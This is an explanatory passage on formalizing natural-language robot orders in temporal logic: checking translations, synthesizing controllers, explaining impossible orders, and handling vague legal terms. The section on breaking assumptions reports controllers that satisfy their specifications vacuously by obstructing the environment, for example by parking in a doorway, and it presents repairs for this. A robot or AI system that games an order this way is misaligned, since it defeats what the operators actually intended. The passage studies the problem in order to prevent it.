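| One model compares the requirement with the formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind back-translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement over the second row came from fewer false alarms about faithful statements. Catching unfaithful statements matters more for a robot's orders. The share caught rose slightly on Dafny, to 94.5 percent, but it fell slightly on Isabelle and Rocq, and fell from 95.9 to 88.4 percent on Lean.

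When Amster and colleagues let the first model see the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as would be expected if the descriptions had begun to echo the requirement.

Stronger models benefit less from back-translation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single direct comparison, and a version of back-translation that also showed it the formal statement added little. A person who can't read the formula still needs the English, however good the models become. But the study had no human readers, and its statements were not in temporal logic. Participants in the capture-the-flag study gained nothing measurable from English text, although that text rendered the symbols line by line instead of describing them fluently.

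Back-translation can also hide an error if the same model translates in both directions. Suppose a model treats `W` as if it required continuing permission. If a worker wants continuing permission, the model will choose ¬`ward` W `ok` and then describe the formula as requiring it. The description matches what she wanted, but the robot follows reading A.

The scores above don't measure this risk, because the researchers planted the errors instead of collecting a translator's own mistakes. They do cite an earlier comparison that used DeepSeek-V3 throughout, on Lean statements a model had written. Back-translation did clearly worse there than direct comparison, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.85. Using a different model for the back-translation should reduce the risk, though models from different companies can share mistakes. A program with fixed rules, like the one that produces ACE's paraphrases,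 would not share a language model's misreading, but its English may be so stiff that a busy reader skims it.

### Reviewing places and steps

A user can check some parts of a translation without knowing formal logic. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, a robot system that turns an instruction into a temporal-logic specification and links the specification's propositions to objects and places around the robot. LIMP presents its interpretation of the task for review before the robot acts. If the user corrects something, the system prompts the language model again.

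In the hospital, such a review might list the two samples, the blood lab as their destination, and the ward as a place to avoid until a nurse gives permission. The worker, who meant the pathology lab, would see the mistake at once. A back-translation containing only "the lab" wouldn't reveal it. A list of steps would also show her whether the robot plans to collect both samples before it leaves.

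The review would not help her choose between readings A and B, because "avoid the ward until a nurse gives permission" fits both. Names and steps are easy to check because they leave out how long each condition applies.

Quartey evaluated LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. The main translation scores cover LIMP's first attempt, before any correction, so they don't measure how much the user's review improves the translations. LIMP did worse on instructions with implicit preferences. Quartey concludes that a formal specification can preserve an interpretation without ensuring that the user intended it. A review can help with implicit preferences only if the user notices that the translation leaves out something she never said.

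### Comparing formalizations in two languages

Another approach is to catch mistakes before the user sees a translation. The simplest version generates several translations and keeps the most common meaning, but models often repeat the same mistake. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a program must return the last position at which a list of numbers drops, or −1 if it never does. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is 1, counting from 0. Of the 30 formulas Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for this task, only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of accepting −1 even for lists that do drop. Keeping the most common meaning would therefore select the mistake.

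Their remedy is to have the model formalize the same request in two languages in which it can't easily repeat itself. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes ten formulas for the task in ordinary first-order logic.
2. A program cuts these formulas into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two new languages. It cuts in different places for each, so the same formula has a different structure in the two languages.
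3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver accepts a specification if it can prove it equivalent to one in the other language.

The researchers compared this with voting and with a round trip. In the round trip, a model translates a formula into English and back, and a solver accepts the original formula if the new one is equivalent to it. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are collections of programming tasks.

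| Share of tasks | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the model's initial formulas was correct | 39.2% | 13.0% |
| Two languages accepted a specification | 29.8% | 8.8% |
| Voting accepted a specification | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| The round trip accepted a specification | 64.6% | 52.0% |

Voting and the round trip accepted specifications for far more tasks than had a correct one, so many of the accepted specifications must have been wrong. The round trip can miss errors because it never compares the formula with the original request. If the model accurately describes a wrong formula, translating that description back produces the same wrong formula.

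The two-language check is stricter than voting but far from reliable. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 44 and 69 percent of the specifications it accepted passed every test for correctness, compared with 26 to 63 percent for voting. Using a second language made shared mistakes only somewhat rarer. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25.2 percent of the time when both were in ordinary logic, and 21.9 percent when they were in different new languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent. Both languages come from the same ten formulas, so a misunderstanding present in all ten can pass the check.

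Disagreement between the languages may be more useful than agreement. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the task description does not cover an empty second word. For this case, eight of ten specifications in one language gave "false", while all ten in the other gave "true". Someone who had sampled only one language would have seen strong agreement and probably not asked the user about it. The conflict shows that the user needs to decide how to handle this case.

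### Judging an example

A distinguishing trace is a sequence of events that one reading accepts and another rejects. The user decides whether the events are acceptable, without having to read either formula.

To find one for readings A and B of the ward rule, a program asks a solver for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. Because B implies A, it has to be a trace that A accepts and B rejects. A short example is `{ok} {ward} {}`:

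| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse is giving permission | Yes | No | No |
| The robot is in the ward | No | Yes | No |

Reading A, ¬`ward` W `ok`, accepts this trace because permission comes at moment 1, before the robot enters. Reading B, G (`ward` → `ok`), rejects it because the robot is inside at moment 2 and nobody is giving permission then.

The system could ask the worker, "A nurse says it is fine and walks away. A minute later, the robot enters the ward. Is that all right?" If the worker answers yes, the system drops B, and if she answers no, it drops A.

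Suppose again that she wants permission to last an hour. She will answer yes, because a minute is within the hour, and the program will be left with A, which lets the robot in forever. The result is wrong even though she answered correctly, because an example can only distinguish between the formulas that the program is comparing. To arrive at the rule she wants, the program would need the one-hour rule among its candidates and a second example in which the robot enters two hours later.

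The best evidence that examples help people comes from programming. Lahiri summarises a study of TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" shows that each shared element should appear only once. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84 percent of the time with the tool and 40 percent without it. The study was small and included only programmers, and a single output is easier to judge than a long series of robot movements. Even so, the improvement is much larger than any that the capture-the-flag study found from changing how a formula looks.

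Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, reduce the risk that the right formula is missing from the candidates by searching systematically rather than relying on a few translations from a language model. The user first labels ten example traces as acceptable or not. The program then generates every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels, apart from some redundant ones. It picks one formula as its current guess and asks the user about a trace on which the guess and a rival formula differ. Each answer eliminates every formula it contradicts, including either the guess or the rival.

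In one example, a robot must follow each pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. A simpler candidate translation requires only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The program distinguishes the two by presenting a run with two pickups in a row and then a delivery, which the user rejects.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi route. When it compared its guess with all remaining alternatives, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time, even when it generated as many as 5.1 million formulas. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces for the first group and 12.5 for the second, including the initial examples. A shortcut that considered only three alternatives at a time was less reliable because it sometimes stopped while better formulas remained.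 In the simulated worlds, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on how it ordered the alternatives.

In these experiments, a program simulated the user and never made a mistake. A person who mislabels one trace could eliminate the formula she wants, and the program would then find the best match among the wrong ones. Roy and Huang also let the user give hints in English, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent. Incorrect hints did not harm the full comparison when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to consider first. When it used them to narrow the search, the number of successful runs with arbitrary traces fell from 100 out of 100 to 74 or 58, depending on the type of hint.

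Generating every formula also works only when the formulas are small. The target formulas had at most seven symbols, and the program's size limit was just above the target's size. With a limit of nine, one run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. If each moment lasts a minute, a permission that lasts an hour needs a far longer formula in LTL, so this program would miss the worker's meaning too. An engineer could shorten the formula by adding a proposition for "a nurse gave permission within the past hour", but only after someone had thought of the one-hour rule.

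### Making it easier to say no

For the hospital order, the worker could confirm the lab by name and the ward rule by example. A blind back-translation would also help, because reading "after that it may enter at any time" might prompt her to mention the hour that no example had tested. An engineer who writes a standing rule for every robot in the building could reasonably spend longer and label a dozen traces.

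How the system asks probably matters as well. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, because people tend to approve a specification when it is the only one they see. They also suggest showing example runs beside the specification.

The same tendency could affect answers about examples. If the worker is inclined to say yes, asking "Is that all right?" steers her towards reading A, the looser one. If the system instead described the same events and asked, "Should the robot have waited outside?", a careless yes would select reading B, and a mistake would probably cause a detour rather than an unwanted visit to the ward.

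## Checking that the order can be carried out as meant

Once the worker has approved a formula, a program can test it before the robot sets off. An English order has no exact conditions to test, so a porter may discover only halfway down the corridor that it is impossible. With a formula and a model of the robot and the building, a solver can make four checks:

| Check | What it establishes | An order it would flag |
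|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Whether some course of events obeys the order | F `ward` ∧ G ¬`ward` (go to the ward but never be in it) |
| Realizability | Whether some controller can guarantee the order, whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions | F `ok` (the robot can't make a nurse give permission) |
| Vacuity | Whether the order holds for a trivial reason | G (`ward` → `ok`), for a robot that can't reach the ward anyway |
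| Conflict with standing rules | Whether the order is impossible alongside rules already in force | F `ward`, in a hospital where every robot must obey G ¬`ward` |

Realizability is a stricter requirement than satisfiability, and many satisfiable orders don't meet it. The strong-until version of the ward rule, ¬`ward` U `ok`, is unrealizable for the same reason as F `ok`. Other orders are unrealizable because they would require clairvoyance, as Pnueli (2006) pointed out in *Synthesis of Designs*. For example, a robot can't follow an order to switch on a light now if and only if a nurse will give permission an hour later.

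A program can test for vacuity by replacing part of the formula and checking whether the new formula still holds. If the robot can't reach the ward, G (`ward` → `ok`) holds even with `ok` replaced by "false", so the permission makes no difference. The order may be harmless, but someone should find out why the map has no route to the ward.

A conflict can involve several sentences, any two of which are compatible. Andresel and colleagues had their translator, LTLGUARD, process "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The result was

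G (`request` → F `granted`) ∧ G ¬`granted` ∧ F `request`,

which no trace satisfies. Without the last part, a trace with no requests satisfies the formula vacuously, so a satisfiability check alone would find nothing wrong.

The same check can expose translation errors. When the second sentence was "no request shall be granted", the translator wrote `G ¬request`, which forbids requests. The solver again found a contradiction, but this time the conflicting parts revealed the mistranslation. When the sentence was instead "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or". The combined formula is satisfiable, so the check would have missed both the conflict and the error.

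### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis checks whether an order is realizable and, if it is, builds a controller for it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes this as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment chooses what the robot senses, such as `ok`, and then the robot chooses where to go and what to do. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, the program turns that strategy into a controller. Otherwise, the environment has a strategy that prevents this, and the order is unrealizable.

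Suppose the desk, the ward and the lab lie in a row, each one step from the next. The robot must reach the lab and obey G (`ward` → `ok`). If permission never comes, it cannot do both. If the engineer adds the assumption G F `ok`, that a nurse gives permission again and again, the robot can meet both requirements. It waits at the desk, enters the ward when the nurse gives permission, and leaves for the lab at the next step.

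If crossing the ward takes two steps, the order becomes unrealizable again, because a nurse can satisfy the assumption and still withdraw permission after every first step.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated robot that herds animals. One rule required it to start herding any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and another required it to start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. A third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. These rules clash only when a dog and a cat appear at the same time, but the robot can't prevent that, so the program produced no controller. The researchers fixed the order by suspending the cat rule whenever the robot senses a dog.

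### The cost of full LTL and the GR(1) form

For full LTL, both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula, according to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016), so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially. An algorithm that took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for a formula of length *n* would take about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and about 18 quintillion when *n* is 6. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to one next state. He adds that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

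Robot synthesis became practical when researchers restricted the formulas. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, describe General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), whose central condition has the form

(G F *p₁* ∧ … ∧ G F *pₘ*) → (G F *q₁* ∧ … ∧ G F *qₙ*).

The environment must make each *p* true again and again, and the robot must do the same for each *q*. An engineer can add starting conditions and rules about what may change from one moment to the next. These rules directly define the legal moves of the game, so the program avoids the computationally heavy construction that arbitrary LTL needs. The computation grows with the square of the number of states. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of propositions, but the program avoids the second exponential that arbitrary LTL adds.

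Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, specified a controller for a small robot. One version of the specification had 7 assumptions, 12 guarantees and 23 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 8.4 million combinations. On an ordinary laptop, the program checked realizability in 0.2 seconds and built a controller with 3,412 states in another 1.8 seconds.

The restriction excludes some useful formulas. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that GR(1) can't express that something becomes true at an unknown time and then stays true forever, which is what F G `s1` requires of the first sample. An engineer can often substitute a similar formula, in this case G (`s1` → X `s1`) ∧ G F `s1`, which is slightly stricter because it forbids anyone to move the sample after it first arrives.

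Goals in GR(1) must be met repeatedly, forever, so even "go to the lab" needs a workaround. The system described in the next part adds a "memory" proposition that becomes true when the robot reaches the lab and stays true. The goal is for this proposition to be true repeatedly, so a single visit keeps meeting the goal. In LTLMoP's structured English, by contrast, "visit" makes the robot keep returning to the lab forever.

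### Tracing an impossible order to its words

A nurse can't do much with the answer "unrealizable". Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, described one of the first systems to explain in English why a robot can't carry out an order. Their examples involve a hospital assistant. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, give a fuller account of the method:

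1. The system translates each sentence and records the translation as a tree. The user's sentence is at the top, short descriptions such as "Do not go to 'kitchen'" are in the middle, and formulas are at the bottom.
2. If synthesis fails, the system looks for a minimal core. This is a set of requirements that are impossible together but become possible if any one of them is removed.
3. It follows the formulas in the core back up the tree and shows the user the sentences they came from.

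To find the core of an unsatisfiable order, a solver checks whether the robot can obey its rules for one step, then two, and so on. At the first length where the robot can't, the solver returns the parts of the order that conflict. For an unrealizable order, the system can use the environment's winning strategy to set what the robot senses, then run a similar check. If that doesn't work, the system removes the robot's rules one at a time and repeats the realizability test, which takes longer.

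One of the hospital orders has four sentences: "Don't activate your camera in any restricted area", "Avoid the lounge", "Start in hall_c" and "Always activate your camera". The restricted areas are all rooms except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The system correctly lists all four sentences as the source of the conflict, although the first and last seem to be enough to cause it. If the robot could enter the lounge, it could turn the camera on as it moved there from the hall. If it started in the closet, it could stay there and film forever.

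In another example, the user tells the robot "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". This order is satisfiable but unrealizable, because the robot cannot obey both commands if the user walks into the kitchen. The system demonstrates the problem with a game in which the user plays the robot. The environment moves the person being followed into the kitchen, and when the user tries to follow, the system blocks the move and displays the rule against entering.

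The user can drop that rule or add an assumption that the person never enters the kitchen. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), the robot itself identifies the assumptions it needs. An added assumption should get as much scrutiny as the original order, because it excuses the robot from following the person if they enter the kitchen anyway.

Lignos and colleagues also had 14 people command a simulated search-and-rescue robot. Judging by its own responses, the system understood 526 of the 559 commands they analysed, or 94.1 percent. This is encouraging evidence that people can use such a system without training, but the study didn't test whether they can fix an impossible order after reading the explanation.

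### Obeying an order by breaking its assumptions

Many realizable orders have the form "if the environment meets certain assumptions, do the task". A controller can satisfy such an order without doing the task by making the environment violate those assumptions.

Suppose nurses bring samples to the robot through a door. The worker orders it to keep delivering samples as long as nurses keep coming through:

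G F `through` → G F `delivered`.

The robot can obey the order without delivering anything by parking in the doorway. No nurse can then get through, so the "if" part of the formula is false and the whole formula is true.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

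Synthesis programs can produce such controllers because they look for any winning strategy, and making the assumptions fail is often a short one. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) tested a standard tool called slugs on a maze of six cells with two robots. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot would keep visiting the remaining two. If the other robot didn't move at once, the controlled robot parked in the middle passage forever, blocking its way.

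It also happened to Maoz and Ringert's Lego forklift, which sometimes stopped and never moved again. They had assumed that its station sensor wouldn't change while it stood still, and that driving forward would eventually take it away from a station. If the forklift drove forward and was still at the station one step later, it could stop there for good. Stopping there made the second assumption false, so the forklift no longer had to make its deliveries. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by labelling each of the controller's moves with its purpose. One purpose was to prevent the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states, and later ones were too large to inspect by hand.

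The simplest repair is to rewrite the assumption so that the robot gains nothing by interfering. For the hospital door, it could be

G F (`through` ∨ `blocking`),

where `blocking` means that the robot is in the doorway. A robot that parks there now makes the assumption true, so it still has to deliver. Maoz and Ringert repaired the forklift's order in a similar way. But the engineer has to think of every way the robot could interfere, such as by blocking the corridor that leads to the door.

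A program can help find such cases by swapping the roles in the game and checking whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the robot does. The original assumption, G F `through`, fails this test because the robot can block the door. But the test is strict, and many reasonable assumptions about people who share a corridor with a robot also fail it.

GR(1) synthesis already prevents one way a robot could escape its obligations by making the environment break its rules. As Bloem and colleagues explain in the 2014 paper, the robot must obey its "never" rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. A plan to block the door tomorrow doesn't excuse entering the ward without permission today. But the robot never violates a goal such as G F `delivered`, which requires deliveries to keep happening, at any single moment, so it may still park in the doorway to escape that goal.

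Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis method instead. Their algorithm accepts a controller only if, at every point in every run, the environment still has some way to meet its recurring goals. In the maze, the resulting controller lets the other robot pass before it crosses. The worst-case amount of computation grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1). The worker could not get this result by adding another LTL formula to her order, because LTL describes what happens in a run and cannot express whether the environment could still meet its goals.

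*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment. The best ones ensure that the assumptions and guarantees both hold. Next come controllers that meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold and always leave the environment a chance to satisfy the assumptions. If that is impossible too, a controller can still leave open some course of events in which both hold. The method produces a controller at the highest achievable level and works for all of LTL, but it takes doubly exponential time, which GR(1) avoids.

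### When an assumption fails by accident

An assumption about the environment can also fail without the robot causing it, and the controller may then no longer have to meet the order's safety requirements. Maoz and Ringert assumed that their forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. In one version, an unsteady distance sensor reported more than two. This violated the assumption, so the specification no longer required anything of the controller, and the forklift drove forward without stopping for obstacles.

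An engineer can reduce this risk by making important rules unconditional. In the hospital, G (`ward` → `ok`) should not depend on nurses coming through a door. The order could be

(G F `through` → G F `delivered`) ∧ G (`ward` → `ok`).

If the nurses stop coming, the robot may give up on deliveries, but it still must not enter the ward without permission. A realizability check shows whether the robot can always obey this unconditional rule. For rules that depend on assumptions, some synthesis methods tolerate a limited number of violations of those assumptions or require the robot to do as well as it can after one.

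### What the guarantee covers

Synthesis guarantees that the controller satisfies the formula in the engineer's model of the world. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume in their model that the sensors are always right. If someone carries the robot to another region, the controller will probably have no valid next move and will halt.

A plausible model can still be wrong in some situations. Maoz and Ringert first assumed that after a turn, the forklift would no longer see an obstacle. They inspected the resulting controller and found no problem, but when they ran it, the real forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped.

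Quartey treats whether a robot's model matches reality as a separate question from whether the robot understood the request. Synthesis does not establish either one. If a grounding error sends the samples to the blood lab, the formula can still be satisfiable, realizable, non-vacuous and compatible with every standing rule. Reading A, which opens the ward permanently after one permission, can pass the same checks even if the worker wanted the permission to last an hour.

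The engineer may learn more from a failed check. If the only route runs through a ward that takes two steps to cross, reading B is unrealizable, and she has reason to ask how long she meant the permission to last.

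## Vague terms and standards of reasonableness

If the engineer asks how long the robot may use the ward after a nurse says "fine", the hospital worker may answer, "As long as it reasonably needs." A porter could act on this, but no operator in LTL or STL means "reasonably". Orders to carry the samples "carefully" or deliver them "without undue delay" raise the same problem. Someone has to either replace the vague words with an exact condition or leave a gap in the formula for a person or a model to fill.

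### Borderline cases and open texture

A vague word has borderline cases, in which someone who knows the language and all the facts still can't say whether the word applies. For example, a ten-minute delivery involves no "undue delay" and a three-hour one does, but a 25-minute delivery may be hard to classify even when its duration is known exactly.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a related problem in 1945, which he called open texture. A word that seems exact today may not be in a case nobody foresaw. He imagined an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one, because nobody had such an animal in mind.

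The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that careless drafting is not the only cause of this uncertainty. The drafters wanted a quiet park, but until the toy car turned up they had not decided how much quiet to give up for the children's enjoyment, so a judge has to decide when the case arises.

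The hospital order has open texture too. Suppose the hospital later installs a software agent to handle routine requests for the nurses, and this agent tells the robot that the ward is fine. A porter would probably notice that the worker never considered this case, and ask. The robot's software will set `ok` to true or false depending on how an engineer wrote the code that recognises permission, and nothing in the formula will flag the case as new.

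### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Louis Kaplow drew the distinction this way in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators settle its content before anyone drives. If they instead ban "excessive speed", they set a standard, and a court later decides what speed was excessive for a particular driver on a particular road.

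Courts can gradually turn a standard into a rule. German law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, report that court rulings have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. They found no figure for cars, so they used the truck figure.

"Without undue delay" is a standard, and a program that plans a delivery needs to know what it requires before the robot leaves.

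### Formalizing "without undue delay"

Suppose the order is "Take the two samples to the lab without undue delay." The simplest option is a numeric threshold, such as 20 minutes:

F[0,20] (`s1` ∧ `s2`).

A planner can work towards this formula, and anyone can check afterwards whether the robot satisfied it. But "undue" concerns the reason for a delay as well as its length, and the formula specifies only the length. A robot would satisfy it by idling at its charger for ten minutes and arriving after 19 minutes, but would violate it by arriving after 21 minutes because it made way for an emergency bed.

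A condition can sometimes replace the number. German law also requires an overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, interpret this as the moment at which the car has left a large enough gap to merge:

G (`merging` ↔ `safe_to_return`).

The hospital could similarly require the robot to keep moving whenever its route is clear, which would excuse the wait for the emergency bed. But small changes to such a formula matter. Esterle and colleagues deliberately relaxed the overtaking rule to mean that the driver must not return before it is safe, so their version no longer requires the driver to return promptly, or at all.

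Another option is fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The hospital could give "the delivery was timely" a degree of 1 up to 15 minutes and let it fall steadily to 0 at 45 minutes. A 25-minute delivery would then score (45 − 25) / (45 − 15), or about 0.67. An STL robustness score is also graded, but it measures the margin from a threshold that someone has already chosen.

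The score removes the sudden jump at 20 minutes, but someone has to choose two numbers and the shape of the line between them. If the robot must decide whether to set off or call for help, it also needs a cut-off score, which brings back a threshold. Fuzzy logic can also make a contradiction partly true. A 30-minute delivery is timely to degree 0.5 and not timely to degree 0.5, so under the usual rule that "and" takes the lower value, "the delivery was timely and not timely" is half true.

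Supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed for vague language in the 1970s, avoids that result. It treats a vague word as having many permitted exact versions. A sentence is true if it is true in all of them, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise neither. If the hospital permits any deadline from 15 to 45 minutes, the three methods compare as follows:

| Delivery time | 20-minute threshold | Fuzzy degree of "timely" | Deadlines from 15 to 45 minutes |
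|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Timely | 1 | Timely in every version |
| 25 minutes | Late | 0.67 | Neither |
| 60 minutes | Late | 0 | Late in every version |

Under supervaluation, "timely and not timely" is false at every delivery time, because no single deadline makes it true. But many cases are left undecided. A cautious robot can aim for 15 minutes, which meets every version of the deadline, but if the quickest route takes 25, supervaluation doesn't determine whether it should go. The limits of 15 and 45 minutes are also exact, although "undue delay" has no exact limits.

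The last option is to leave the word undefined. The formula contains a proposition `timely`, and a nurse or a trained classifier decides whether it is true. This option stays closest to what the worker said, because a nurse can take the emergency bed into account. But the nurse decides only after the delivery, so a planner can't use that judgment to choose a plan. A classifier could evaluate a plan in advance, though it may treat two similar delays differently, and retraining it may change the order's meaning even if the formula stays the same.

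### How "a safe distance" becomes a formula

The most concrete work on this problem concerns road traffic. German law generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Rizaldi and colleagues divide the work of formalising such rules into codification, which gives a rule its logical form, and concretisation, which defines its predicates. They consider concretisation harder. In their legal analysis, they found no fixed value for a safe distance, because it depends on the road surface, the vehicles' speeds and the driver's reaction time.

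Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on statutes, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Without the few seconds' grace they allow when another car cuts in, their rule is

G (`same_lane` ∧ `car_ahead` → `gap` > *d*).

The required distance *d* is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* − *v*ₗ² / 2*a*ₗ + *vt*.

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *a* is its maximum braking rate and *t* is its reaction time, while *v*ₗ and *a*ₗ are the speed and maximum braking rate of the car ahead. A car that brakes at a constant rate travels *v*² / 2*a* before it stops. The equation therefore adds the following car's braking distance to the distance it covers during its reaction time, then subtracts the braking distance of the car ahead.

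The researchers set the reaction time to 0.3 seconds and the braking values to 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead. If both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the result is

*d* = 900/20 − 900/21 + 30 × 0.3 ≈ 45 − 42.9 + 9 ≈ 11 metres.

That is about two and a half car lengths. The paper lists the values behind it as "user-defined parameters", so another user can change them. No court or legislature chose them. Esterle and colleagues use a reaction time of one second, which would raise the distance to 32 metres with the same braking values. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, assume that the following car can brake at only 6 m/s². Putting that value into the calculation above, with everything else unchanged, gives 41 metres.

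Other researchers define a safe distance differently. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) interprets the German rule as a three-second gap. *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking vehicle safety rules, tests whether the car would take more than two seconds to hit the one ahead if both kept their speeds. If the speeds are equal, the cars would never collide, so the test accepts any gap.

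| Meaning of "a safe distance" | Gap required when both cars drive at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| More than two seconds to a collision at current speeds | Any gap |
| Room to stop, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds | 11 metres |
| Room to stop, with a reaction time of 1 second | 32 metres |
| A three-second gap | 90 metres |

All four conditions are exact, and a program could check any of them without error. But a car 20 metres behind another would meet some of them and fail others.

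The choice of values also affects how law-abiding human drivers appear. Maierhofer and colleagues found that 63 percent of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles kept the distance their formula required. Esterle and colleagues found that drivers on a German merging road were too close about 8 percent of the time. These two figures measure different things, but Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study did, which they attribute to including a reaction time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* scores compliance by degree and reports that drivers violate the distance rule by about 10 percent on average.

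### Leaving the borderline cases open

A program that monitors traffic doesn't have to classify every case. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects when a driver has certainly obeyed it and one that detects when a driver has certainly violated it. This is close to supervaluation, although they don't use the term.

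Their distance rule is an example. The law requires drivers to keep the distance only "generally", and they may be closer in a convoy or when starting off after a wait in traffic. The violation version therefore applies only to vehicles that are outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h). The obedience version has no speed condition. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s outside a convoy is classified as neither violating nor obeying the rule, and a lawyer could review the case separately.

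Researchers identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalized 111 of them. Only 62 percent of the formalized rules were complete, because the rest depended on terms that the researchers could define only partly or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms caused this incompleteness, and about half of those were vague legal concepts.

An automated car has to apply traffic rules while driving, so its designers must decide in advance how vague terms apply in borderline cases. Lin and colleagues had a language model propose driving manoeuvres and a program check them against formal traffic rules. In one case, as the car approached a junction, the program found a manoeuvre that avoided any collision. But the car couldn't keep the required distance without breaking the rule against braking abruptly "without reason", so the program rejected the manoeuvre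 and stopped the car.

A judge would probably accept restoring a safe distance as a reason to brake abruptly, so the English wording lets a driver follow both the rule on braking and the rule on keeping a safe distance. Lin and colleagues count abrupt braking as justified only when the car is carrying out an emergency plan, which can make the two rules conflict. Maierhofer and colleagues also allow it when the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead.

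Strict rules also had drawbacks in simulated motorway driving. In one setting, the cars avoided every collision whether or not the program enforced the formal traffic rules, because the program already allowed for anything the other cars might do. With the rules, they kept the required distance for 28.4 of 30 time steps instead of 25.0. But emergency braking rose from 3.8 to 25.9 percent of the steps, and the average distance travelled fell from 114 to 86 metres. Much of this happened because the car was already too close at the start of most simulations, so the figures overstate the effect on a car that starts at a legal distance.

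### Simulating a careful driver

Some traffic standards define safe driving by describing a kind of driver instead of specifying a distance. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without a human driver for part of a journey. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), such a car must minimise risks at least as well as a "careful and competent human driver".

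The regulation makes this testable by including models of such a driver. One is based on reaction time, and another, the fuzzy safety model, uses fuzzy logic. A tester simulates a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in, and checks whether the model avoids a collision. If it does, the collision counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too.

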